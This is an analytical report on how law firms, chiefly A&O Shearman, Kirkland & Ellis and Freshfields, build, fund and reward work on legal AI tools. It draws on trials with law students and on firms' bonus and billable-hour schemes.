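Filippo Crosara, a partner who works on loans to heavily indebted companies, says the loan agent reviews loan agreements, extracts data from them and compares them across a portfolio. The firm has not published the steps its lawyers and Harvey took to build it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes each step for a similar kind of tool, which helps the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check debt collection cases in which the debtor never responded. Both tools have to find the answers to a set of legal questions in a long file.

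A&O Shearman's regulatory and finance lawyers have worked with the central group on a Vantage module for reviewing loan transfers, because new EU rules for banks take effect in January 2027. They built and tested a prototype before showing it to clients. A bank might need to know, for instance, which of its 3,000 loans it can transfer to another lender. The task suits an AI tool because the same questions come up thousands of times and most of the answers are in the documents, and lawyers are well placed to spot such tasks early.

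"Can the bank transfer this loan?" is too broad a question for the tool, so the lawyers would divide it into smaller ones. Does the borrower have to consent? Does the borrower's silence count as consent, and after how many days? Does the bank still need consent once the borrower has defaulted? For each question, the lawyers would write down which wording counts as a yes and what to do if two clauses conflict. In Los Angeles, the researchers revised their instructions for seven legal requirements several times with judges and court attorneys before settling on a final version.

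The lawyers then answer the questions themselves for a sample of documents, so that they have correct answers to compare with the tool's. Worledge and colleagues had law students do this for 188 cases, with three students reviewing each case independently. The students agreed on most answers, but on one requirement they matched only 88% of the time, and the researchers used the majority answer. A practice would need a senior lawyer to settle such disagreements.

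Each review took a student 14.1 minutes on average, so the full set of answers took about 133 hours. The files averaged 55 pages. If a loan agreement took two hours to review, the same exercise would take 1,128 hours, or 22% of the 5,100 hours that the imaginary practice must spend on building AI tools each year. Practices can't tell whether a tool works without this exercise, but they may be tempted to skip it because it is tedious and produces nothing to show a client.

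Engineers build the system around the lawyers' questions. The Los Angeles system turns scanned pages into text and finds the few pages most likely to answer each question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model then copies out the relevant passages. The software checks that each passage really appears in the file and discards any that doesn't. After this check, the model recommends an answer, with its quotations linked to the original pages so that a person can verify them.

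Worledge and colleagues used 20 of their cases to improve the tool and kept the other 168 for testing it. A practice should separate its documents in the same way, because a tool can do well on the examples its builders used and badly on new ones. When the loan tool gets an answer wrong, a lawyer has to work out why. The lawyer rewrites the instructions if they were unclear, but an engineer has to improve the search if the software missed the right page. A&O Shearman says that hundreds of its lawyers test early versions of its products and suggest changes.

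Tools need maintenance after they are built. Banks change their standard terms, courts interpret clauses differently, and the AI company replaces its model. After each change, someone has to rerun the sample documents and correct whatever no longer works. In Los Angeles, judges were already considering a stricter view of some evidence while the researchers were evaluating their tool. A practice that builds a new tool every year will spend a growing part of its 3% maintaining the old ones.

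### Usage and sales

The firm's main evidence that lawyers find its AI tools useful is how many lawyers use them. In September 2026, 96% of partners and 93% of lawyers used the tools, completing more than 558,000 "activities" in ContractMatrix and Harvey, Chronicle.lu reported. The firm has about 4,000 lawyers, so each user averaged roughly 150 activities that month, or seven every working day. AI has clearly become part of ordinary work at A&O Shearman.

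The firm doesn't define "activity", so one could be a one-line question or the review of a whole contract. The count also doesn't show whether the answers were right or how long lawyers spent checking them. The bigger problem for judging the 3% rule is that the count combines ContractMatrix with Harvey. If most of the activities were questions to Harvey's general assistant, the count is a poor measure of the value of tools that the firm's own lawyers helped to build.

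Sales would be better evidence, because a client that renews a licence presumably finds the product worth the price. The firm says demand for ContractMatrix's AI services rose ninefold in twelve months, but "demand" could mean customers, users or documents, and a ninefold rise is much easier from a small base. In 2025 Wakeling told Legal IT Insider that ContractMatrix was "a nice business that has seen a lot of growth", but the firm had no plans to disclose its revenue.

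The firm also earns money from the agents. Clients and other law firms pay a subscription or a fee based on use, and A&O Shearman and Harvey share the revenue in proportions they have not disclosed. Suppose the firm's share and its ContractMatrix licences together brought in $20m a year. That would be about 0.5% of the firm's revenue and less than a fifth of the $111m in fees that 3% of its lawyers' time might otherwise earn. Unless sales are much higher, most of the return has to come from the firm's own legal work.

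Artificial Lawyer's *A&O Shearman To Profit Share With Harvey on Agentic Tools* (2025) was sceptical about the sales, pointing out that other firms had sold products to rivals without much effect. It saw a strong element of marketing in the announcement and expected the agents to do laborious fact-finding, not the work partners most want to keep. That seems a fair reading of what the firm disclosed about the agents. But the firm has a better sales record than most. From 2002 it sold online legal guidance on derivatives and risk through aosphere, which was valuable enough for private investors to buy.

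### What trials with law students found

Researchers have not published a controlled test of A&O Shearman's tools. The best independent evidence comes from randomized trials, in which chance decides who works with AI, so differences in the results are unlikely to reflect differences between the people. The table gives the results of three such trials, one of which tested two tools. Percentages compare work done with AI to work done without it.

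| Trial | Participants | AI tool | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | 59 law students | GPT-4, a general model | Large savings | Slight and inconsistent gains |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025 | 127 law students | o1-preview, a general model | 12–28% less on five of six tasks | About 10–28% better on four of six |
| Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025 | The same students | Vincent AI, a legal research tool | 14–37% less on five of six tasks | 8–15% better on four of six |
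| Worledge and colleagues, 2026 | 66 law students | The Los Angeles court tool | 25.9% less | 6.0% more accurate |

The earliest study, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that AI made legal work much faster but hardly better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found that AI also improved quality. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), the gains came mainly from clearer, better organized writing, and the evidence that AI made the work more accurate was mixed. Neither of the tools in the 2025 study improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, which was the only deal work tested. That is a warning for A&O Shearman, whose best-known product drafts contracts, although one short agreement is a narrow test.

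A later comparison was more favourable to AI drafting. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per task while the tools took seconds. Those times exclude a lawyer's check of the AI draft, which can be the slow part. When the researchers asked 72 lawyers who already use AI what would make them use it more, the most common answer, from 35%, was output that is easier to verify.

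The tool tested in the Los Angeles trial comes closest to what the 3% rule is meant to produce, because it combined specialist rules with an outside model. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the tool, and each student reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training. Students with the tool made 62% fewer errors on one question, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. They sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the tool's mistakes. On most requirements they were also more accurate than the tool alone, which supports A&O Shearman's practice of keeping a lawyer responsible for the result.

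A tool's design can determine whether it helps at all. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Lawyers who know how their colleagues read documents could help design such tools even if they never work on the software itself.

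All these trials used students, and experienced lawyers may gain less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), a survey of the research, reports that Vincent AI mostly made students faster, especially the less skilled ones. In April 2026 Nick Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published another trial, of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to summarize an unfamiliar legal rule wrote better memos and finished sooner. But when students had 20 minutes to revise a later memo with AI, many made it slightly worse, and the strongest students were the most at risk, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's summary of the trial.

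If that pattern holds in practice, a tool that a partner builds may help the partner less than it helps a junior lawyer in another office. But AI companies have since replaced every model in these trials with stronger ones, so the results probably understate what a current tool can do.

### Whether better general models will replace them

A practice might spend a year teaching a tool to review loans, and the next general model might then do it just as well without the teaching. Something like this has already happened to Harvey, which had its own AI model adapted for legal work. Wakeling once gave that model as the reason for building Harvey into ContractMatrix. By mid-2025, general models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were beating Harvey's model on Harvey's own benchmark, according to *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, a note by the investment research company Sacra. Harvey dropped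 the model and now sends each task to whichever outside model suits it.

Schwarcz and colleagues' trial also gives some support to the objection. The general model, o1-preview, improved quality more than the specialist tool, Vincent AI, and deepened the legal analysis in three of the six tasks. Vincent AI was more reliable, with three invented facts or sources in the students' work against 11 for o1-preview. But Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), so the trial can't separate the effect of the legal features from the effect of the model.

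A&O Shearman's stated reason for the 3% rule is that AI works best with its lawyers' expertise built in. Francesca Bennetts, a partner in the central group, describes the products as containing 20 to 30 years of the lawyers' legal and market knowledge. Much of that knowledge is private, so even a very capable general model won't have details such as which compromise a particular bank accepted last month unless someone supplies them.

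Some evidence from outside the firm also suggests that a general tool needs more than a few relevant documents. Experienced public defenders in New Jersey gave NotebookLM, a general Google product, a small set of relevant legal briefs and asked it 100 questions. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems with 66% of the answers, including invented material, missing points and a poor grasp of the legal context. But the lawyers didn't ask a specialist tool the same questions, and a newer model might have done better with the same briefs.

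Instructions that tell a model how to reason, or that split a job into very small steps, will probably lose value as models improve. Schwarcz and colleagues raised the same doubt about tools that write prompts for their users, because newer models are better at working out what a user needs. A bank's playbook, the firm's past contracts and a set of documents with correct answers should last longer, because a stronger model can use them too. Practices would be wise to spend more of their hours on those materials than on elaborate instructions, and to make sure they can change the model a tool runs on.

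Competition makes the lawyers' own contribution more important, because A&O Shearman can't gain a lasting advantage from software its rivals also have. In November 2026 Addleshaw Goddard, another London-based firm, announced that it would give Harvey's software to its workforce of more than 3,400, as Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption* reported. A&O Shearman even sells its rivals some of the expertise it has added to the software, for a share of the revenue.

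It would take a practice fairly little work to find out whether its tool is worth keeping. It could give the specialist tool and the latest general model the same background documents and a set of loan agreements that its lawyers have already reviewed. Lawyers would then check both sets of answers without knowing which system produced them, and record how long the corrections took. If the general model did as well, the practice could retire its tool and spend the hours on something else. A&O Shearman has not published such a comparison.

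## How firms credit and reward lawyers for AI work

A lawyer who builds an AI tool instead of billing clients can miss an hours target and lose a bonus. Some firms therefore credit the time, and others pay for AI work separately.

### What an associate can lose

A&O Shearman's US associates need at least 2,000 hours to qualify for a year-end bonus, according to Bloomberg Law's *A&O Shearman Targets 2,000-Hour Mark for Associate Bonuses* (2024). City AM's *City law firm ties bonuses to office attendance* reports that the firm's newly qualified lawyers in London must bill at least 1,750 hours and meet other criteria.

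Suppose an American associate bills 1,960 hours and spends another 60, or 3% of 2,000, on an AI tool. With credit for those 60 hours, the associate reaches 2,020 and qualifies, but without it falls 40 hours short. The 2024 policy gives some credit for "investment hours", which include training and personal development. Tool-building would fit this category well if the firm chose to count it.

Associates can lose a large bonus if the time they spend building AI tools doesn't count towards their billable-hours target. Under a scheme that Simmons & Simmons, a London firm, planned for summer 2025, associates who record more than 1,800 billable hours get a bonus of 25% to 40% of salary. For the most junior, that is £30,000 to £48,000, according to Legal Cheek's *City law firms turn to bonuses*. One of these junior associates who was on course for 1,820 hours but spent 50 of them on an uncredited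 project would finish on 1,770 and lose at least £30,000.

Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that in November 2026 the New York State Bar Association told lawyers not to charge clients for time spent learning a new AI tool. A client may agree to pay for a tool designed for that client, but otherwise the firm has to credit the lawyer's time.

### Counting AI hours towards the target

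The most direct remedy is to count an hour of AI work like an hour billed to a client. Ropes & Gray, a Boston firm with more than 1,500 lawyers, started doing this in the United States in November 2025. Its first-year associates can count up to 400 hours of AI training and experiments toward their 1,900-hour requirement, according to Above the Law's *The Grace To Dabble*. They try more than 15 approved tools, get hands-on training and meet in "mentoring circles" to discuss what has worked. The firm collects the uses they find and shares them with other lawyers.

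Four hundred hours is about a fifth of the year, or seven to eight times what the 3% rule would take from an average lawyer. But Stephen Embry, who wrote the Above the Law article, doubts that Ropes & Gray is giving up much revenue. First-year associates know too little to earn the firm a lot, and many clients refuse to pay for their work. The 3% rule depends on experienced lawyers, whose time clients will pay for, so Ropes & Gray's scheme is a poor guide to what A&O Shearman's will cost.

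Ropes & Gray has since extended the scheme twice. It added trainees and newly qualified lawyers at its European offices, who test the firm's tools and pilot new ways of handling client matters, according to City AM's *Ropes & Gray offers junior lawyers 20 per cent billable credit*. By November 2026, it also let its more than 1,000 associates and counsel (senior lawyers who are not partners) credit 100 hours each, as *Latham & Watkins devotes $1M to AI program for associates* (Robert, 2026) reports.

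For a lawyer with a 1,900-hour target, the 100-hour allowance is 5.3% of their time, more than A&O Shearman's 3%. If 1,000 lawyers used all of it, they would spend 100,000 hours a year on AI, about half of what the 3% rule requires from a much larger firm. But the allowance is an optional maximum that a busy associate can ignore, while 3% is a minimum that an A&O Shearman practice must meet however busy it is.

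Most of the credited time at Ropes & Gray is spent on learning. The exception is the TrAIlblazer Cup, a 2026 contest in which 25 teams from the firm's seven American offices built working AI tools for real legal tasks. Each team combined first-year associates with summer associates (law students working at the firm for a few weeks). They received full billable credit, which the partner Elizabeth Reza said gave the contest the same standing as their other work. Ropes & Gray plans to use the results more widely and to learn from the eliminated teams' ideas.

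The contest is the part of the scheme most like the 3% rule, although the people building tools in it were beginners. Beginners can spot tedious work because they do a lot of it, but a senior lawyer would still have to supply most of the expertise.

Holtzman Vogel, another American firm, credits associates in their first three years with up to 100 hours annually for approved courses, workshops, supervised case simulations and AI applications for their own practice. The last category might include some building of tools, but the allowance is mainly for training.

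### Bonuses and prizes

Several firms have offered money for AI use instead of changing their hours targets. In April 2025, the British firm Shoosmiths promised to add £1m to its staff bonus pool if people at the firm entered one million prompts into Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant, within a year. Partners' prompts counted, but partners and business services directors could not share the money. According to City AM's *Law firm Shoosmiths ties bonuses to AI usage*, the bonus was worth about 1% of salary to everyone else, and four prompts per person per working day would be enough to reach the target.

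Simmons & Simmons set a vaguer but more demanding test. Since 1 May 2026 it has rewarded fee-earners (staff whose work it charges to clients) for "meaningful" use of generative AI. Legal Business' *Simmons brings in new bonus scheme* describes this as widening the range of unbilled activities that can count towards a bonus. Routine document summaries and standard training don't qualify. The firm had good reason to exclude them, because a bonus for simply using AI would mostly have paid people for what they were already doing. Simmons & Simmons' *The legal profession is changing* reports that 87% of the firm's fee-earners were already using Percy, its in-house AI tool, at the beginning of 2025.

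CMS offers up to £5,000 to employees of its UK partnership, which also has offices in central and eastern Europe, the Middle East and Asia-Pacific, for their use of AI. Partners, heads of business services and people employed to develop AI are not eligible. Employees must be nominated, and must use AI regularly and have improved their own work or the client's experience, or helped colleagues learn. The amount depends on the contribution and on how many people qualify. Legal Business' *CMS becomes latest firm to incentivise AI usage* reports that CMS will pay twice a year, starting in December 2026.

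Adrian Bell, who runs CMS in the UK, said the firm wanted new products and sources of income, not just a count of clicks. He described the bonus as a 12-month addition to a system based on hours, meant to give lawyers "a bit of thinking time". CMS also offers fee-earners an ordinary bonus of up to 20% of salary. For someone on £100,000, that is up to £20,000, four times the most the AI scheme pays, so a lawyer who had to choose between the two would go back to client work.

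CMS excludes AI developers from its AI bonus, which makes sense because building tools is already their job. Copying that exclusion under the 3% rule would be a mistake. If a practice took three lawyers off client work to build tools full time, those lawyers would lose their chance of both an hours bonus and the AI bonus.

Latham & Watkins, one of the largest American firms, announced its own scheme on 10 November 2026, five days after A&O Shearman announced the 3% rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *Latham launches $1m AI awards programme for associates* that the firm has set aside $1m for associates who "lead or materially contribute to" AI projects that benefit clients or the firm. All associates are eligible, and the firm will take nominations and review them in spring 2027. Robert reports that it will judge the significance and impact of each contribution and whether others can use it on a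 larger scale.

The wording allows for tools made by many people, as most useful ones will be. But $1m is a small sum for a firm of more than 3,500 lawyers. Split among 50 associates, it would be $20,000 each, and Latham hired about 400 first-year associates in 2024 alone. Associates must also put in the time months before they find out whether they will get any of the prize.

### A&O Shearman's link between AI and pay

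Since summer 2026, A&O Shearman has taken AI use into account in the bonuses and performance reviews of associates, partners and business staff. The firm looks separately at how people use AI to be more productive and whether they make precedents (model documents) and prompts that others can reuse.

The separation matters because the two kinds of work look different in a firm's records. Suppose one associate uses Harvey to halve the time she spends on contract reviews, while another spends a week writing prompts that 30 colleagues then rely on. If the firm measured only personal productivity, the second associate would seem to have had a poor week, and the 30 colleagues would get the credit for the time saved. Practices are also supposed to produce reusable material under the 3% rule, so this part of the review is the closest the firm has come to paying people for building tools.

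The rule is also unusual in covering partners, who know the most about their field. Most of the other schemes cover only associates or other employees. A partner who contributes nothing to the practice's tools could now have that raised in a review.

The firm has not published how much weight AI work carries, and a good review may not help an associate who misses the hours target. If the American threshold of 2,000 hours still applies and AI work affects only the size of the bonus, the associate in the earlier example, who billed 1,960 hours and built a useful tool, would get no bonus. The firm could fix this by counting all the hours spent building tools toward the threshold.

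The table compares the schemes, with the 3% rule itself in the last row.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Learning, using or building | Optional for the individual | What the firm measures or judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ropes & Gray credit | First-years, up to about 400 hours; other associates and counsel, 100 | Mostly learning | Yes | Hours |
| Ropes & Gray contest | Summer and first-year associates | Building | Not stated | The tools, with credit for hours |
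| Holtzman Vogel credit | Associates in their first three years, up to 100 hours | Mostly learning | Yes | Hours on approved activities |
| Shoosmiths bonus, 2025 | Staff except partners and business services directors | Using | Yes | Prompts across the whole firm |
| Simmons & Simmons bonus | Fee-earners | Using | Yes | Whether use is "meaningful" |
| CMS bonus, up to £5,000 | Employees except partners, heads of business services and AI developers | Using, sharing and new ideas | Yes | Contribution, plus regular use |
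| Latham & Watkins awards | Associates | Leading or contributing to projects | Yes | Significance, impact and scalability |
| A&O Shearman reviews and bonuses | Associates, partners and business staff | Using and making reusable material | No | Productivity and reusable material, separately |
| A&O Shearman 3% rule | Practices | Building | Up to the practice head | Hours |

### Whether rewards lead to better work

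If a firm pays staff for the number of prompts they enter, they can raise their totals by asking the AI trivial questions or splitting one request into five, without serving any client better. Credited hours have a similar weakness, because an associate who is 20 hours short of target in December can easily make up the difference by experimenting with AI, whether or not the work is useful.

Shoosmiths is the only one of these firms with results that test whether rewards work. Sareen (2025) reports in *Shoosmiths Reaches AI Goal Early To Unlock £1M Bonus* that the firm's staff reached one million prompts by mid-December 2025, more than four months early. David Jackson, the chief executive, concluded that financial incentives "absolutely" work. Trainees and associates wrote most of the prompts, according to City AM's *City law firm Shoosmiths invests extra £1m in firm's bonus pot*. Personal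 assistants used Copilot less than people in other roles, and partners used it much less than junior lawyers.

The bonus may have increased use, as Jackson says, but the result doesn't prove it. The firm had no comparison group without the bonus, the target was low, and office workers everywhere were using more AI that year. A million prompts earned the staff £1m, so each prompt was worth £1 to the whole firm and a fraction of a penny to whoever typed it. Individuals therefore had little reason to cheat, but the money alone is also unlikely to have changed their habits. The monthly progress reports and encouragement from management may have mattered as much.

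The prompts are an even weaker measure of legal work. Shoosmiths stressed that Copilot has no legal training and that staff used it for tasks such as checking emails, summarizing and research, the Law Gazette reported. The firm also said it would watch whether use fell once staff had won the bonus, according to City AM's *Shoosmiths to give staff extra £1m after hitting AI target*.

In June 2026 Shoosmiths changed the measure and put another £1m behind a certificate with four levels. The lowest is for people who understand what AI does and where it goes wrong, and the highest is for those who use it to shape strategy and client relationships. This is an improvement because typing alone doesn't earn a certificate, but passing an assessment doesn't mean that a lawyer will do better work months later.

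Paying lawyers for using AI tools would make even less sense at A&O Shearman, where almost all of them already do. The firm needs to know who has made something that other people find useful, which requires someone to look at the work. Simmons & Simmons, CMS and Latham & Watkins have all taken this approach.

Firms will find it harder to measure the value of AI work than to count the hours spent on it. *Does AI Boost Profits?* (Taddia, 2025) reports that Simmons & Simmons' leaders say they see lawyers doing better work with AI but admit that a financial gain is difficult to prove. Other firms seem to have the same trouble. Research by the legal training company BARBRI found that firms are introducing AI faster than they can measure changes in how lawyers behave, according to *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (LawFuel, 2026). BARBRI has an interest in that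 finding because it sells training, but the difficulty is real.

Relying on judgment also leaves room for favouritism. In a survey of law firms' bonus schemes reported by the Law Gazette, almost 90% of firms used discretion to decide bonuses, few checked systematically whether the results were fair, and 38% of participants said their scheme was not transparent. An associate who builds a good AI tool may never be nominated if their supervising partner dislikes AI.

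Reuse is probably the best measure A&O Shearman has of a lawyer's AI work. It is harder to inflate than a count of prompts, because colleagues in another office are unlikely to keep using a bad checklist. The firm could record how many people outside the builder's team still use a tool after six months, and have a senior lawyer check a sample of its output. The count would favour big practices and common tasks, so someone would need to make a separate case for a specialist tool that ten tax lawyers depend on.

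Rewarding useful AI tools doesn't help if associates avoid building them. Ropes & Gray's contest addresses this by giving every team credit for its hours, while the firm still decides which tools are worth developing. A&O Shearman already tracks the hours spent under the 3% rule and considers reusable work in its reviews. If it also counted those hours towards associates' targets, they could build tools without risking their bonuses, and the firm could reserve extra rewards for the tools people use.

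## Kirkland's $500 million and the choice between cash and lawyers' time

A firm can avoid much of the trouble of crediting lawyers' hours by paying other people to build its tools. Kirkland & Ellis, the world's largest law firm by revenue, has chosen this approach. On 28 May 2026 its chair, Jon Ballis, said the firm had set aside $500m to create its own AI platform, according to the Financial Times' *Kirkland & Ellis to spend $500mn building its own AI technology*.

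### What Kirkland's money buys

Ballis expected the firm to spend more than $100m in 2026 and hundreds of millions more in the next three to four years. Kirkland will also keep paying for licences to other companies' AI tools, which the $500m doesn't cover.

He said 180 technology professionals were working on the platform. In mid-June Bloomberg Law's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Gambit Requires a Cast of Hundreds* (2026) reported that Kirkland's AI and innovation team had more than 180 engineers and data scientists, but that only about 50 dedicated AI engineers were then at work. Kirkland employed just over 15 of those, and partner companies supplied the other 35 or so. The firm was also advertising for a director to run clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that AI models run on, but wouldn't say whether it had bought any. LawFuel lists chips among the things the money pays for,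 but Kirkland hasn't confirmed this.

The firm hasn't published a breakdown. If each of the 50 engineers cost $500,000 a year, they would account for $25m, or a quarter of the first $100m. The rest would have to cover the other technical staff, the suppliers' fees and computing.

Kirkland needs its lawyers' time too. More than 250 of them, including about 100 equity partners, are helping to design the platform by explaining how they do their jobs. If each gave 200 hours a year, their 50,000 hours would be worth $50m at $1,000 an hour. Kirkland describes the $500m as money from its revenue, so the figure probably excludes this time.

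The equity partners bear the cost directly, because the firm is paying out of current revenue and will have less profit to share in the short term. They can afford it. LawFuel's *BigLaw’s AI Arms Race Just Escalated* puts Kirkland's profit per equity partner at $11.1m, up roughly 20% in a year, or about $1.85m each. Kirkland has 100 equity partners working on the platform. Even if it had no others and spent the $500m in three years, each would give up $1.67m a year, less than the latest rise. The firm surely has many more equity partners than that, so the cost to each is much lower.

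### The work with Palantir

A week after Ballis's announcement, Kirkland launched the plan's first product with Palantir, a data analysis company that works mostly for governments. The "fund formation engine" is for lawyers who help private equity managers raise money from investors. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) said the engine would serve more than 1,000 lawyers, about a quarter of the firm.

Raising a fund involves many documents that have to be consistent with one another. Large investors often negotiate their own terms in a side letter, which adds to the main contract, and the manager has to keep track of every promise for years. Palantir supplies what it calls an ontology, a layer of software that connects scattered records to real things such as a fund, an investor or an obligation. If a pension fund asked for lower fees, a lawyer using such a system could look up what the manager had already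 promised other investors, and what similar managers had agreed to, before drafting a reply.

Erica Berthou, a Kirkland partner, gave two reasons for not buying a ready-made tool. She said such tools can't connect the many parts of a deal, and that they draw on widely available knowledge, so they serve needs that firms have in common. The second reason is almost the same as A&O Shearman's argument for the 3% rule. Global Legal Post's *Kirkland co-builds AI platform with tech firm Palantir* reports that Kirkland talked to many technology companies and chose Palantir for its data security, track record and talent.

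In *5 Key Takeaways From Kirkland's Fund Formation Engine* (2026), Kirkland & Ellis promises drafting and analysis in minutes instead of days, but it has published no test of this. It also hasn't disclosed Palantir's share of the $500m. Harris-Davison's *Kirkland & Ellis partners with Palantir for AI-driven private equity work* (2026) reports that the Palantir deal is one of many Kirkland plans.

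Kirkland could also choose where to begin, and it started with a practice central to its business. The 3% rule distributes effort by the size of each practice, so A&O Shearman's lawyers will build tools even in fields where a good one would earn very little.

### Freshfields and Anthropic

On 23 April 2026, Freshfields (2026) announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to design legal applications and agents together. Their priorities include contract review, drafting, research and due diligence. Freshfields will also use Claude in all 33 of its offices and get early access to Anthropic's future models.

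Anthropic is also a client of Freshfields. Over the first 12 months, lawyers on both sides plan to work out new ways for the firm to deliver its advice to Anthropic. Freshfields can therefore test these methods with a willing client, though few of its other clients will know as much about AI.

Freshfields pays Anthropic an undisclosed amount, and Anthropic is not allowed to train its models on the firm's data, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic may later sell the jointly developed tools to other law firms, including Freshfields' rivals. The two have not disclosed who will own the tools or whether Freshfields will get a share of the sales. Without a share, Freshfields would be paying to help develop products for its competitors, and its main benefit would be getting them first.

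The agreement allows Freshfields to use other suppliers. The firm has worked with Google since 2025, and its lawyers can choose between Claude, Google's Gemini and other models on the firm's own platform, as Legal Business' *‘A glimpse into the future’* explains. Gil Perez, the firm's chief innovation officer, complained that sellers of legal AI usually don't reveal which models they use or how to adjust them, according to the Law Gazette.

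### The sums on one footing

Kirkland's revenue was $10.6bn in 2025, nearly three times A&O Shearman's $3.7bn, although each firm has around 4,000 lawyers. The table converts the commitments to yearly amounts. Most accounts spread Kirkland's $500 million over three to four years, but the table also includes a five-year version because Ballis may have meant 2026 plus up to four more years.

| Commitment | Yearly amount | Share of revenue |
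|---|---|---|
| A&O Shearman, whole $1.1bn over five years | $220m | 5.9% |
| A&O Shearman, fees forgone if clients would have bought every hour | $111m | 3.0% |
| A&O Shearman, cash | Unknown, under $110m | Under 3.0% |
| Kirkland, $500m over three years | $167m | 1.6% |
| Kirkland, $500m over four years | $125m | 1.2% |
| Kirkland, $500m over five years | $100m | 0.9% |
| Freshfields | Undisclosed | Unknown |

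Nobody outside A&O Shearman can tell whether its $1.1bn commitment is a bigger investment than Kirkland's $500m, because most of the $1.1bn is lawyers' time, valued at a rate the firm hasn't explained, while Kirkland's sum appears to be all cash. If time makes up 93% of the $1.1bn, A&O Shearman will spend about $80m in cash, less than a sixth of Kirkland's budget. If time makes up 51%, the cash comes to $539m, more than Kirkland's. Both splits fit the firm's statement that most of the sum is time, and the two firms' cash spending would be equal if time made up about 55%.

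Counting Kirkland's lawyers' time, at the assumed $50m a year, would add $200m over four years and bring the firm's total to $700m.

A&O Shearman's cash spending can't exceed an average of $110m a year, so Kirkland will spend more cash each year if it uses up its $500m within four years. But A&O Shearman's partners may be giving up more relative to income. Even if clients would have bought only half of the hours used to build AI tools, the firm would forgo fees equal to 1.5% of revenue, close to the top of Kirkland's range, in addition to any cash it spends.

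Freshfields probably needs the least money of the three. At an invented price of $200 a month for each of its 5,700 users, access to Claude would cost about $14m a year, under half a per cent of the firm's revenue. Joint development would add to that, mostly in staff time.

### Who owns the tools and who can back out

| | A&O Shearman | Kirkland & Ellis | Freshfields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds | Lawyers in every practice, a central group, Harvey and Microsoft | Engineers and outside companies, with about 250 lawyers | Its innovation lab, with Anthropic |
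| Who pays, and when | Partners, in fees forgone over five years, plus some cash | Equity partners, in lower profit from 2026 | The firm, on undisclosed terms |
| Who owns or sells the tools | The firm licenses ContractMatrix and shares revenue from four agents with Harvey | Kirkland owns them or has the right to | Ownership undisclosed, but Anthropic may sell them |
| Main suppliers | Harvey, Microsoft | Palantir and others it hasn't named | Anthropic, Google |
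| What outsiders can see | Products on sale | Job adverts and launches | Launches |

A&O Shearman and Kirkland both have tools for fund formation, but rivals can pay to use A&O Shearman's, while Kirkland's suppliers may not sell its platform to anyone else. Kirkland therefore has to earn back the whole $500m through its own legal work. Saunders, in *Kirkland & Ellis has form for building its own technology*, describes a similar earlier project, a database of past mergers that the firm used to spot trends in deal terms. He says such moves have arguably helped it become the largest firm by revenue. That is possible, but it is hard to separate the database's effect from the other causes of Kirkland's growth.

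All three firms depend on outside AI models. Kirkland probably won't build its own large language model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age*, but it has designed the platform so that it can swap models. Palantir, whose software holds the connections between funds, investors and promises, would probably be harder to replace. A&O Shearman relies on Harvey to choose models for many tasks, and Harvey uses Claude, according to Legal Cheek's *Freshfields and Anthropic partner up to build legal AI tools* (2026). So some of A&O Shearman's tools may already run on models from Anthropic, which is building legal products with Freshfields.

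None of these commitments is easy to check. In October 2026 Kirkland told *The American Lawyer*, a magazine that ranks firms by income, that it would stop giving revenue and profit figures to the legal press after 2026 (Carolino, 2026, *Kirkland & Ellis will stop reporting financial information to media*). Those figures never listed AI spending separately, but they would have shown whether partners' profit dipped. Kirkland also gave Bloomberg Law no target for the return on the $500m and didn't say what would make it reconsider.

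Kirkland would still find it awkward to abandon the project quietly, because it would have to dismiss or reassign a large technical team and end its contracts with suppliers. A&O Shearman could drop the 3% rule more easily by excusing busy practices one year at a time, and nobody would lose a job or notice a missing payment. This makes the promise weaker, but it also means a mistake would cost the firm less. If general AI models overtake the firm's own tools in 2028, its lawyers can go back to billing clients for that time.

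### Lawyers or engineers

The best argument for using lawyers is that they know things engineers can't find out for themselves. Kirkland's behaviour supports this, because the firm had $500m to spend and still asked for time from about 100 equity partners, whose hours are among its most expensive. The Los Angeles court tool also depended on judges and court attorneys to define what counted as a correct answer.

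Lawyers may also be more willing to use a tool that their colleagues made, but there is little evidence for this. Almost all of A&O Shearman's lawyers use its AI tools, but that figure includes use of Harvey's general assistant. Most fee-earners at Simmons & Simmons use the AI tool Percy, which Saunders reports a technical team built entirely in-house, so lawyers will readily adopt software that engineers wrote. The cash saving is easier to defend, especially for a practice whose lawyers have idle hours.

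Engineers can do things that most lawyers can't, such as making a search work reliably across thousands of badly scanned pages. AI is narrowing that gap. The Law Gazette describes lawyers becoming confident at "vibe-coding", or telling an AI system in plain words what software to write. It also mentions Tristan Sherliker, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, who used open-source software to build a free tool that assembles documents for court. But such a tool is far simpler than a system that tracks promises to investors across many funds, where an unnoticed error could put a client in breach of contract.

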